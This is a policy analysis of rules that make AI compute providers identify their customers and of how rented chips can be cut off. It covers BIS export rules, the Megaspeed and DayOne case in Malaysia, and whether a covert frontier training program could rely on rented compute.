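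In practice, providers need to do more than have customers fill in a form at the start. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) had already advised data centers in June to write export controls into their contracts, monitor how customers use the infrastructure over time, and examine riskier deals more closely. It also suggested a procedure for escalating doubtful cases. Morrison Foerster similarly told operators in November to reassess their customer checks promptly.

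Another BIS rule, on ownership, suggests what the agency may expect when a customer's answers are incomplete. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies that are at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% 'Affiliates' Rule Across Entity List* quotes BIS as saying that this created "an affirmative duty to determine the ownership" of the other parties to a transaction, so comparing names with a list was no longer enough. According to Steptoe's *BIS Significantly Expands Restricted Parties Through a New 50 Percent Rule*, an exporter that finds a listed owner but can't establish the size of its stake has to resolve the doubt, apply for a license or find an exception before it can ship.

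That rule controls who may receive goods, so it does not directly settle who may rent them. BIS also suspended it for a year during the dispute over rare earths, until 9 November 2026 according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). But exporters and data centers would be unwise to assume that BIS will accept "we could not find out" as an answer under the remote-access rule.

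### Permission to report

A provider that finds something suspicious may not be free to tell the government, because American law generally prohibits cloud companies from handing over a customer's content or records without legal process. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, a company that wants to report its suspicions faces legal risk even if it believes a foreign adversary is exploiting its service.

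The Cloud Security Act, Gottheimer and Moolenaar's bill on voluntary reporting, would remove some of that risk for reports about customers linked to American adversaries. They announced it on 26 June 2026, and it was formally introduced as H.R. 9546 on 30 June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Cloud Security Act*, 2026). Its official title refers only to "exceptions for notifications to the United States Government". Moolenaar said in the announcement that the bill would require companies to verify their users' identities, but the announcement's description of the bill includes no such requirement.

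Banks must report suspicious activity, and the law protects them when they do. The Cloud Security Act would give cloud providers similar protection but would not require them to report. It would help a provider that already wants to report a customer, such as one that discovers a weapons laboratory behind an account, but would do little about a provider that would rather keep the income. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

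Gottheimer's earlier draft of 11 January 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was much stronger. It would have made American providers verify foreign customers and report the results to the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency when a customer was associated with certain foreign entities. The Commerce Department would have had 180 days to write the regulations. The draft's title refers to training AI models, but the draft allowed customers to be barred only for malicious cyber activity, so a company training a frontier model peacefully would have appeared in the reports but kept its account.

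| Measure | Who signs | Who owns | Who uses | For what | Resulting duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal of January 2024, apparently never final | Foreign customers of American providers | Beneficial owners | Through resellers' own checks | Large AI training that could aid cyberattacks | Check; report some training; refuse when ordered |
| January 2026 licenses for chips going to China and Macau | The buyer, as part of its license application | Ultimate parent of listed remote users | Remote users linked to eight places | Military and weapons uses barred | Check; disclose users to BIS; refuse barred users |
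| Remote-access rule | Customers generally | Direct and indirect owners | Includes users behind an intermediary | Needed to apply the recommender exemption | Check; refuse above the threshold without a license |
| Cloud Security Act, not yet law | No check | No check | No check | Suspected misuse, if noticed | None; reporting permitted |

Under the remote-access rule, a provider that turns away a doubtful customer doesn't appear to have a general duty to tell BIS. The customer can then try another provider, which starts its own check without knowing about the first. Banks have the same problem with rejected applicants, but their reports give the authorities a chance to notice a pattern.

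### Malaysia, Singapore and other hosts

Countries that host the chips have mostly regulated the movement of hardware and the ownership of local companies. In July 2025, Malaysia announced that anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips needed a permit and had to notify the government 30 days in advance. This rule addresses smuggling through Malaysia, but it doesn't apply to a Chinese company that uses chips in Johor without moving them out of the country.

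Malaysia also requires companies to tell the corporate registrar who their beneficial owners are, normally anyone with a stake of at least 20 percent. The company whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia had registered an entity in Kuala Lumpur, so a truthful filing would have named the people behind it. But the register is not open to the public, and the data center didn't need the register to learn who its customer was. Cloud providers in Malaysia need a license from the communications regulator, but the licensing system is not designed to screen customers by nationality or purpose.

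Singapore keeps a similar register of people who control more than 25 percent of a company, also closed to the public. Its government said in February 2025 that it had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it expected companies to deal honestly. That month prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would end up using servers sold through Singapore. A supplier's check on a customer can therefore have legal force even in a country that does not enforce the American restriction, provided that the supplier asks a clear question and keeps the answer.

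Neither Malaysia nor Singapore appears to have a general rule requiring providers to identify the ultimate parent of every large compute tenant, find out what it is training, or report it. Indonesia has required companies to declare their beneficial owners since 2018, but that is also a rule about companies, and Indosat would have learned nothing new about INF Tech from it alone. For now, Malaysian and Singaporean providers have to make these inquiries mainly because they need American chips. BIS has threatened consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, which may persuade the two governments to add duties of their own.

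### How often shell companies pass

A shell company has legal papers but little or no business. It may have an innocent purpose, such as owning a building, but it is also the standard way to hide an owner. *Global Shell Games* (2012), by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested how easily someone can get one. Posing as consultants, the researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. International standards require such firms to identify a company's real owner.

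Of the replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Mentioning the rules in the email did not make firms more careful, and offering to pay extra for confidentiality made them considerably less careful.

These figures measure how often firms ask for proof of identity, and failing to ask is easier to fix than failing to spot a good forgery. They also cover only the firms that sell companies, and a bank should make its own check later. Some firms that never replied may have meant their silence as a refusal. Leaked records from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca suggest that the problem went well beyond replies to first emails. An internal audit in 2015 found that the firm knew the real owners of only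 204 of the 14,086 companies it had set up in the Seychelles, or about 1.4 percent.

A provider of large clusters is better placed to check its customers than these firms, which had thousands of clients and sold companies for perhaps a thousand dollars each. At the $3.09 per chip-hour in Datasection's Osaka contract, the 334 B200s that exceed the BIS threshold would cost about $9 million a year. A provider can afford to visit the customer's offices before signing a contract of that size, and it has few such customers to visit. But a contract that large also gives the provider a stronger reason not to look closely. In the Malaysian case, the data center itself suggested the local entity. Of the experiment's findings, the one about extra payment probably applies best to compute providers.

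### Four hard cases

Suppose an AI company founded in Beijing moves its headquarters and parent company to Singapore but keeps most of its engineers in China. A provider that checked who signed the lease and who owned the signer would find a Singaporean company both times. If the move is real, the headquarters test may no longer cover the parent. But if the engineers in Beijing work for a subsidiary that has its own headquarters there, the provider may still be supplying compute indirectly to a Chinese company. The provider would notice this only if it asked who would use the chips. It would also have to ask again during the lease, since a company can move into or out of China after it signs.

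A provider that sells through a reseller often has no contact with the user. Banks face the same problem when they hold accounts for foreign banks and process payments for customers they have never met. They examine the foreign bank's checks on its customers and can demand information about particular payments. A compute provider can write the same rights into a reseller's contract, and the remote-access rule gives it good reason to. This works if the reseller is honest and its customers are stable, but works poorly if the reseller is hiding them, which is why the doubts about Megaspeed's customers mattered so much to American officials.

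The ownership test may give no clear answer for a joint venture. Three Chinese companies might each own 20 percent of a venture in Kuala Lumpur, with a Malaysian partner holding the other 40. Together the Chinese companies own 60 percent, but none is obviously the ultimate parent. BIS's suspended ownership rule partly addressed this by adding together the stakes of owners on the Entity List, according to Kharon, a company that sells data for ownership checks. BIS also treated a significant minority stake or shared leadership as a warning sign. The remote-access rule's headquarters test does not add stakes together. A careful provider would find the Chinese owners and then have to work out whether the venture was using the compute for itself or for one of them.

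The last case is a new firm that places one very large order. Its documents can all be genuine and its owner's name can be on no list, because there is nothing yet to find. The best evidence is the source of its money. A company with no products and six employees that orders $9 million of compute a year must have a backer, and the backer's identity will often explain the order. Banks' experience is most useful here, since a mismatch between a customer's size and its transactions is one of their oldest warning signs. But plenty of honest AI start-ups also fit this description, and a provider that refused them all would lose some of its best customers. It would still learn very little if it accepted a letter from any investor.

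### What providers object to

Companies and trade groups made most of their arguments in 21 comments on the Commerce Department's first outline, in 2021. Most said that identity rules would be a burden, and the most common complaint was cost. Many asked for a risk-based approach in which a provider decides how much checking each customer needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that some providers would face costs. It adapted the duties to each provider's size and risks and offered an exemption to companies with good enough security practices.

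Cost is a serious objection to checking every foreigner who rents one server for an afternoon, but a weak one to checking the tenants of large clusters. Even a $50,000 investigation would add only about half a percent to the first year's bill for the 334 B200s.

Providers also worried about customers' privacy, particularly under European and Californian law. BIS replied that the information was either unprotected or fell under exceptions to those laws, and the 2021 order required limits on who else could see it. Commercial secrecy is the more practical concern for corporate tenants, since an AI developer may not want competitors to learn how much compute it has. A provider can address that concern by verifying the customer's name and keeping it confidential. Reporting to a foreign government is harder to reconcile with a promise of confidentiality, and a Malaysian provider may reasonably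 hesitate to send its customer list to Washington.

Identity checks are probably harder for a large AI developer to evade than for a hacker. A developer that needs thousands of connected chips for months has far fewer sellers to choose from and can't move nearly as fast, so a provider has more time to investigate and the customer has more to lose if caught lying. Some commenters thought the checks would fail because skilled hackers know how to avoid identity verification. That was a fair point about hackers, who need a few servers briefly and can replace them the same day.

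The objection about lost business has changed the most. In 2021 providers warned that foreign customers would move to companies based outside the United States, which would have been easy under rules that bound only American providers. The remote-access rule also applies to a Malaysian provider with Nvidia chips, which removes much of the advantage of moving. Customers could still turn to providers that use Huawei's chips, or to any that are willing to do without future American hardware. How much business those providers can take depends on how many good chips they can get.

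## How rented compute can be cut off

A provider that discovers it has an unacceptable customer can stop the service. A rented cluster also needs a building, electricity, replacement parts and usually a loan, and anyone who controls one of these can end the rental. Several governments with some power over the cluster can end it too. Some of these parties can act within minutes, while others need months.

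### Who can end a tenant's access

The provider has the most direct control, because it can close the customer's account and disconnect or wipe the servers. Cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend service immediately if continuing would break the law or endanger other customers, but require notice if the provider simply wants to end the contract.

A host can cut the power or the network connection, but its contract is usually with the provider, not the company that uses the chips. If the host ends the provider's lease, everyone the provider serves from that building loses access.

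Nvidia and the server makers can refuse to deliver the next order, replace failed parts or support the software, but they can't switch off a chip after delivery. In August 2025 Nvidia publicly denied that its chips contain a kill switch. Pressure from lenders also works slowly. Loan agreements normally require the borrower to obey export law, and a borrower that doesn't may have to repay early. A bank can also refuse to finance the next cluster.

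The US government can act directly on American providers. If the Treasury puts a foreign company on its sanctions list, American companies generally have to stop serving it at once. The Entity List is narrower because it restricts goods, so a listed Malaysian provider can keep running the chips it already has. The US government then depends on hosts, banks and other governments to cut the provider off.

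| Party | What it can do | How soon the tenant loses the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Close the account or shut down the servers | Minutes, or after a notice period |
| Host | End the provider's lease, or cut power or network | Minutes in principle, usually weeks or months under a lease |
| Chip maker or server maker | Withhold new servers, parts and support | A planned cluster never starts; a running one slowly shrinks |
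| Lender | Refuse a loan, or demand early repayment | A planned cluster never starts; a running one may last months |
| Host government | Order or advise local companies to end the service | Days to months |
| US government | Impose sanctions, list a company or refuse a license | At once if an American provider's customer is under sanctions; elsewhere, when the other parties react |
| Tenant's own government | Forbid the tenant to use the service or send data to it | As soon as the tenant complies |

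China's government can also restrict Chinese tenants' use of overseas compute, and it already does so by controlling what data they send abroad. Under rules its internet regulator issued in March 2024, a company needs a security assessment before it exports "important data", meaning information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. It also needs one to export personal information about more than a million people in a year. These rules keep some training in China regardless of which chips are available elsewhere.

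Beijing can also act without publishing a rule. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. China doesn't appear to have a general ban on renting chips abroad, but a similar instruction could end a rental in Johor without any action in Malaysia.

### Owned chips after an embargo

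Except for the Chinese government, everyone in the table can do little to cut off chips inside China, including smuggled ones, so DeepSeek could keep training on its older Nvidia chips after the bans. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the consultancy SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, that would be about 1.15 million H100s, or fewer Blackwell chips, which use more power. The estimate is based partly on gaps between countries' trade statistics and could be far off.

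An embargo gradually shrinks a cluster of owned chips, because the owner can't easily replace the ones that fail. Meta's 2024 report on training Llama 3 lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, including 220 caused by faulty chips or chip memory. At that rate, the cluster would lose about 9 percent of its chips in a year if every such fault destroyed a chip, but a restart fixes many of them. An owner without spare parts could therefore keep most of a cluster running for years, whereas a tenant can lose access to a whole cluster within hours.

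### Megaspeed and its landlord

Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud that Alice Huang founded in 2023, is at the center of the scandal over which Nvidia's chief executive briefly lost his job. *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Free Malaysia Today, reports that Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation and that Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets by the end of 2024. Reporters who visited its Singapore office in October 2025 saw no signs of activity.

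Megaspeed gave Chinese customers remote access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Its wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rented space from data-center owners. According to The New York Times, Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor building owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate.

Reuters later reviewed internal Megaspeed records of about $13.3 billion in deals from 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore unit, appears often in the records. Apex had paid billions in refundable deposits and signed agreements for Blackwell systems and for computing capacity through 2028. The total is a poor measure of how many chips Megaspeed had, because it includes deposits, loans and linked transactions as well as hardware contracts, and the records include about $300 million in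 agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. AsiaOne's copy of the story, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), describes the whole sum as contracts for Nvidia hardware.

American investigators suspected Megaspeed of illegally sending chips to China without a license. Giving Alibaba remote access to those chips in Johor was lawful at the time. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) sets out the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip smuggling. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents, working with Singaporean police, inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The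 Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

That timeline comes from a joint statement of 17 November 2026, in which the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department said they wanted to correct inaccurate information about the case. The New York Times had reported that Commerce stopped its own investigation and handed it over after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the investigators, citing the consent of senior Commerce officials. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) notes that Commerce officials denied that anyone senior had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or had interfered.

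Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. It said Alice Huang had left in August 2025, it had hired outside lawyers to investigate, and no verifiable evidence supported the reports about its business. It also announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Malaysia's trade ministry had begun checking with customs whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026)). On 28 November, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. By late November, there were no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

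On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding seven companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex. Sending them any American item now requires a license, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. In the rule, BIS cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips, but doesn't say that any diversion took place. It could act on that basis without a trial or advance notice. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues.

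The Entity List did not require anyone in Malaysia to evict Speedmatrix. But on 24 November the Malaysian government said it would advise every data-center operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies, according to Tan Ai Leng (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. This advice went further than the American rule because it covered buildings and services as well as goods. The government also corrected the American list, which had placed Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary in Malaysia.

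DayOne, a data-center company that leased 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix, began contacting its lenders the same day. It told them it was cutting ties with MegaSpeed and would formally end the relationship within 90 days, Bloomberg reported on 3 December, citing people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Coglianese, 2026, *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports*). At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 18 megawatts could run nearly 14,000 H100s if none of the power went to cooling.

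DayOne probably dropped Speedmatrix so quickly because it had far more to lose from nervous lenders than from an empty data hall. The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026) reports that DayOne needed to drop Speedmatrix to persuade investors to look at its prospects again. *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in October seven banks had doubled the financing for its Johor sites to 30 billion ringgit, or about $7.3 billion.

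DayOne took about a day to start cutting off Speedmatrix and set a deadline of late February 2027 to finish, so Speedmatrix's customers had time to move their work. But they could not keep their access by changing how they used the chips, because neither DayOne's decision nor the American listing depended on that use. Even if Speedmatrix owned the servers and could move them, the government had advised every other data center operator in Malaysia to turn it away.

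### What followed the November rule

Suppliers and banks began withdrawing from Chinese-linked projects around the time of the remote-access rule. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by Chosun Biz, a South Korean business publication, that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries the rule singles out. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

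SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the Osaka price of $3.09 per chip-hour, that would rent about 155,000 chips for three years, a large part of any plausible total for Chinese rentals abroad. However, the count includes delayed deals, some of which suppliers may revive once they have licenses. The rule also gave shipments already on their way until 21 December to arrive, so some of its effects will appear only in 2027.

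The rule caused only part of this. On 13 November, three days before BIS announced it, bankers said that lenders had stopped about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centers in Malaysia (Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The smuggling scandal and the prospect of new controls had already deterred them.

In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), a property consultant in Johor said that lenders had become more selective and that projects without a clear way to comply with American rules could struggle to find money. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never materialize. But he also said that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, with half of it meant for Chinese clients. Some of that capacity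 was therefore reserved in the hope of finding tenants later, and losing it would not take chips away from anyone.

SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may now train models at home and run the finished ones abroad. That would reverse the pattern of 2025, when they went abroad mainly to train. The change would make sense for a company that fears losing access, because an interruption does less lasting damage to a chatbot than to a half-finished training run. But developers would need enough chips at home for training, which requires the largest clusters.

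### A suspension without notice

Customers do not always get 90 days. Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, owns 49 percent of Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery in western India. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended the company's email, Teams messaging and other services. Nayara said Microsoft had given no notice and had shut it out of its own data, even though it had paid for its licenses in full. It also argued that European sanctions had no force in India.

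Nayara moved its email to an Indian company, Rediff, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, eight days after suspending them, and Nayara withdrew its case. Microsoft said it was talking with the European Union about keeping the services running.

Nayara lost office software, which is much easier to replace than a training cluster, but a compute customer could also lose service because of a government action in a place where neither the customer nor its work is located. A customer renting AI chips would be less likely to get its service back as quickly as Nayara did. Nayara could sue at home, in a country where Microsoft has a lot of business to protect. A Chinese developer using chips in Malaysia would probably have to sue abroad, against a provider that could cite American export rules and perhaps its own government's advice. Microsoft could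 also restore an email account at any time, whereas a compute provider may rent scarce accelerators to someone else during the dispute.

### What a tenant loses

During training, a developer regularly saves the state of the run, called a checkpoint, so that it can continue after a breakdown. A checkpoint is larger than the finished model because it also includes the notes that the training program keeps on how to adjust each weight. In a common setup, each weight, or parameter, takes up:

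2 bytes (working copy) + 4 bytes (precise copy) + 4 + 4 bytes (two running averages of past adjustments) = 14 bytes.

For a model with a trillion parameters, this comes to 14 trillion bytes, or 14 terabytes. There are 8 bits in a byte, so over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying takes

14 × 10^12 × 8 ÷ 10^10 = 11,200 seconds, or about 3.1 hours.

Copying a full training checkpoint of about 14 terabytes off the cluster would take about 31 hours at 1 gigabit per second. To run the model, the developer needs only the working copy of the weights, which is 2 terabytes and takes 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second. The training data may be much larger, but the tenant normally has another copy, since it had to send the data to the cluster.

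A tenant with even a day's notice can save its progress. If it is cut off without notice, it loses about a day of training if it has been copying a checkpoint off the provider's storage every day, and may lose the whole run if it has copied none. Two months into a run on the 10,000 chips that Datasection ordered for Sydney, at $3.04 per chip-hour, the tenant would have spent about $44 million on compute. Few developers would leave the only copy of such expensive work with the provider, but Nayara's complaint about its data suggests that some large companies do something similar with less valuable files.

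A developer that loses its rented cluster can't use a saved checkpoint for further training until it finds another cluster with enough memory and fast enough links. The November measures cut off many tenants and would-be tenants at the same time, so they would be competing for the same remaining chips. According to the disputed Moonshot documents, renting in China could cost about four and a half times the American rate, so the same budget would buy less than a quarter of the compute. The developer could use Huawei's chips instead, but it would have to adapt its training software and check that the run still behaves as before. That could take weeks or months, while competitors keep training.

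A tenant that paid in advance can also lose money. Apex's deposits with Megaspeed were refundable, but a neocloud that has spent its customers' deposits on servers may be unable to repay them if it then loses its landlord and its access to new chips.

### Whether landlords give up good customers

Providers and hosts have good reasons not to cut off a large customer. A cluster built for one tenant may sit idle for months after the tenant leaves, while the loan payments continue. The provider also risks a lawsuit and a reputation for dropping customers under pressure.

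Megaspeed's history supports this objection up to November 2026. The New York Times reported the American investigation in October 2025, but Speedmatrix was still DayOne's tenant more than a year later. DayOne acted only when the listing and the new rule threatened its relations with its lenders, and it did so the next day.

DayOne's decision is weak evidence about very large tenants, because Speedmatrix was a small one. According to Hsiao, DayOne's business had passed a gigawatt, so Speedmatrix's 18 megawatts was less than 2 percent of it. A host that earned half its income from Alibaba would find it much harder to drop that tenant, and might first apply for a license, ask for more time or lobby its government.

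The halted shipments and loans involve far more money, and they suggest that the industry will give up Chinese business on a large scale when its own chip supply is at risk. But most of those deals had not started, and turning away a future customer is easier than evicting one who pays every month. Unless they get a license, providers with large Chinese tenants will have to decide whether to evict them by the rule's February deadline.

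## Whether a secret frontier program could run on rented compute

An ordinary tenant that is evicted loses time and money. If the tenant is a covert program, a hostile government could also discover it through the events that led to the eviction. Renting therefore looks like a poor choice for a covert program, though how poor depends on what the program is hiding and from whom.

### Hidden from whom

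AI laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and outsiders estimate it poorly. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and said outsiders had generally overestimated the figure. This secrecy doesn't make a program covert in the sense used here, because no government or inspectorate objects to the work.

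A tenant needs to deceive its provider only if the provider would object or would tell someone else who would. The Chinese companies that rented chips in Jakarta and Osaka apparently did not need to deceive their providers.

The United States controls the chips through its export rules, so a program hiding from the US government has to conceal the facts that determine whether its provider needs a license, mainly where the user is headquartered and how much compute it gets. Below the compute threshold, the license requirement in the remote-access rule doesn't depend on what the user is training.

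No international agreement limits frontier training yet, so there are no inspectors to enforce one, but researchers have worked out proposals in some detail. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a 2025 proposal that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and register every cluster larger than 16 H100s. The American threshold is 758 H100s, about 47 times higher. Inspectors under such an agreement would want to know about nearly every serious training cluster in the world, whatever the nationality of its user.

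A program can be known to one of these audiences and hidden from another. Datasection, for example, knew who its customer in Osaka was before a newspaper identified the customer as Tencent.

### The argument against renting

The case that rented compute is unsuitable for a covert frontier program has five premises:

1. A frontier program needs very many chips for months.
2. Someone outside the program sees use on that scale.
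3. That party learns who the customer is, or has reason to ask.
4. It then reports the customer or refuses to serve it.
5. Losing the rented chips would cost the program more than relying on worse or fewer chips of its own.

If all five are true, a program that has a choice should own its chips. If any one is false, that gap may let the program run secretly on rented compute, so each needs separate examination.

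### How many chips a frontier program needs

The smallest cluster of full H100 servers above the American threshold has 760 chips. At 40 percent of peak speed, in 90 days they perform

760 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds = 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, one of the best models of 2024. A cluster of only 760 chips could have supplied those hours in about 150 days.

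The largest runs are now much bigger. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, an Italian version of a New York Times article, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 operations. Before that, the largest run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. The table converts these figures into H100s at 40 percent of peak speed and gives the rent for the same work on B200s at Datasection's Osaka price of $3.09 per chip-hour.

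| Training run | Operations | H100s needed for 100 days | Multiple of the BIS threshold | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 960 | 1.3 | $3 million |
| A run of 10^25 | 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 | $10 million |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 39 | $95 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 146,000 | 190 | $480 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | Nearly 10^27 | 292,000 | 385 | $950 million |

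The rent for Grok 4 is close to Epoch AI's $490 million estimate of its training cost, so the price is at least a reasonable guide.

McCandlish's disclosure is the best reason to doubt that a frontier program needs so many chips. According to IT之家, some of the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations advanced the frontier, and some used considerably fewer. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers start at 10^25 operations, because a limit of 10^26 could miss capable models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds that the figures include reinforcement learning and calls them really bad news for agreements that rely on counting compute. One commenter concluded that covert projects are easier than was assumed in a well-known plan for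 pausing AI development.

Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, was less alarmed. He pointed out that McCandlish had said "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest, Fable and Mythos, may have used more. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and this year's better methods cut the requirement to a third, a developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it, and more to match its successors. Nesov's numbers are guesses, and he had just halved his estimate of the chips behind some other Claude models, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because of the disclosure. But his reasoning is sound, and the developer would also need to know the better methods, which the leading laboratories don't publish.

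A program also needs far more compute than its final training run uses. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the Osaka price, that would rent about 1.5 million chips for the quarter. Much of Anthropic's capacity serves paying customers, whom a secret program wouldn't have. But a secret program would still have to run experiments, repeat failed runs and test the result, so 29,000 H100s for 100 days is closer to a minimum than to the full amount it would need.

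Could a program use fewer chips and simply take longer? Rahman uses a formula for the longest training run that makes sense:

T = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending).

A run longer than T loses to one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. At present, the arithmetic a dollar buys grows 1.37 times a year, the efficiency of training methods 3 times and spending on frontier models 3.5 times. The formula uses the natural logarithms of these numbers:

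1 ÷ (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) = 0.375 years, or about four and a half months.

An international agreement that slowed AI development would lengthen this period. Rahman assumes that a strict agreement would limit annual growth to 6 percent for hardware, 50 percent for software and 3 percent for spending, which gives a period of about two years. In that time, fewer than 4,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations. The claim that a frontier program needs very many chips is therefore much better supported today than it would be under such an agreement, although there would also be more time to discover a program that ran for two years.

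According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, a limit on training compute works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models below the limit are not dangerous. Better algorithms threaten both conditions because they let the same cluster train a more capable model each year.

### Who would notice, and what they would do

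A provider will notice a customer with 29,000 chips, since it bills for every one of them, but it may see nothing odd about the customer. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, which Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use, holds the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy less than 3 percent of it for 100 days. Heavy use is not a sign of frontier work either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

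However, a provider deals with each large customer separately, so it doesn't have to find a secret run among all the others. It can often recognize training from power and network measurements. The provider will therefore usually notice a customer running a frontier-scale program, even if it doesn't learn what the customer is hiding.

The provider also has good reasons to ask who that customer is. It is in effect extending credit to someone who will owe it $95 million, and since November 2026 deliberate ignorance has offered little protection under American export law. But a provider that wants the income may prefer a convenient answer, as the Malaysian data center did when it suggested a local entity. Lenders and server makers also ask questions, but mostly about who owns the customer and who will pay, and few have any reason to ask about the model.

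The weakest of the five premises is that the provider will report or refuse the customer. Providers generally have no duty to report, and DayOne was slow to drop Speedmatrix, which suggests that they act mainly when their own chips or loans are at risk. The premise is therefore reasonably safe only when the provider itself has something to lose from the program.

Even if a provider or government acts, it may act too late. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and put it on the Entity List in November 2026. A program that needed 100 days for a training run could have finished at least six in that time. Nothing suggests that a covert program used Megaspeed's chips this way.

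### What a cutoff would cost

Suppose a program could finish a run in four months on rented chips or twelve months on its own weaker ones, but the provider cuts it off halfway through the rented run. If the program has saved its progress, it can finish the other half on its own chips in six months. The total is eight months, four fewer than if it had never rented. Renting is slower only if moving the work takes more than four months, which is possible if the program has to adapt everything to a different kind of chip.

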